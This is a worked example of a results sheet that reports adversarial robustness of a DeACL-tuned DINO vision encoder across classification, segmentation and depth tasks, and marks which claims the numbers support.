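A results sheet gives readers what they need to check a claim. The example below uses the DeACL copy of DINO and one dataset for each task, with scores from Kowalczuk and colleagues. It also shows where the published information is incomplete.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Encoder | DINO Base, 16-pixel patches, tuned with DeACL on ImageNet at ε = 4/255 |
| Undefended twin | The original DINO Base |
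| Adaptors | One linear layer for each task, with the encoder frozen |
| Attack limit | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255; not stated for the task attack on depth |
| Search | 20 steps of 2/255 from a random start; not stated for the task attack on depth |
| Restarts | Not stated |
| Attacks in each column | One |
| Repeated adaptor training | Not reported |

In cells with two numbers, the first is the twin's score and the second is the defended encoder's. R applies to the defended encoder under the encoder-only attack and uses the twin's clean score as c.

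| | STL10 | PASCAL VOC | NYU-Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Accuracy | mIoU | RMSE |
| Score without using the image | 0.10 | 0.035 | Not reported |
| Clean | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.68 |
| Attacker has the encoder only | 0.00 / 0.83 | 0.06 / 0.30 | 1.28 / 0.92 |
| Attacker has encoder and adaptor | 0.00 / 0.23 | 0.00 / 0.02 | 1.79 / 1.71 |
| Worst result for each image | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
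| R | 0.83 | 0.50 | Cannot be calculated |
| Standard error | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The last part of the sheet lists the claims that the numbers support:

- **Supported:** the defended encoder resists the encoder-only attack better than its twin on all three datasets.
- **Supported for STL10 only:** the defence gives substantial protection when the attacker also has the adaptor.
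- **Not supported:** segmentation is more vulnerable than classification. The values of R point that way, but they come from different images and from attacks on different tokens.
- **Not supported:** any ranking that places depth estimation against the other two tasks, because the sheet has no baseline for depth.
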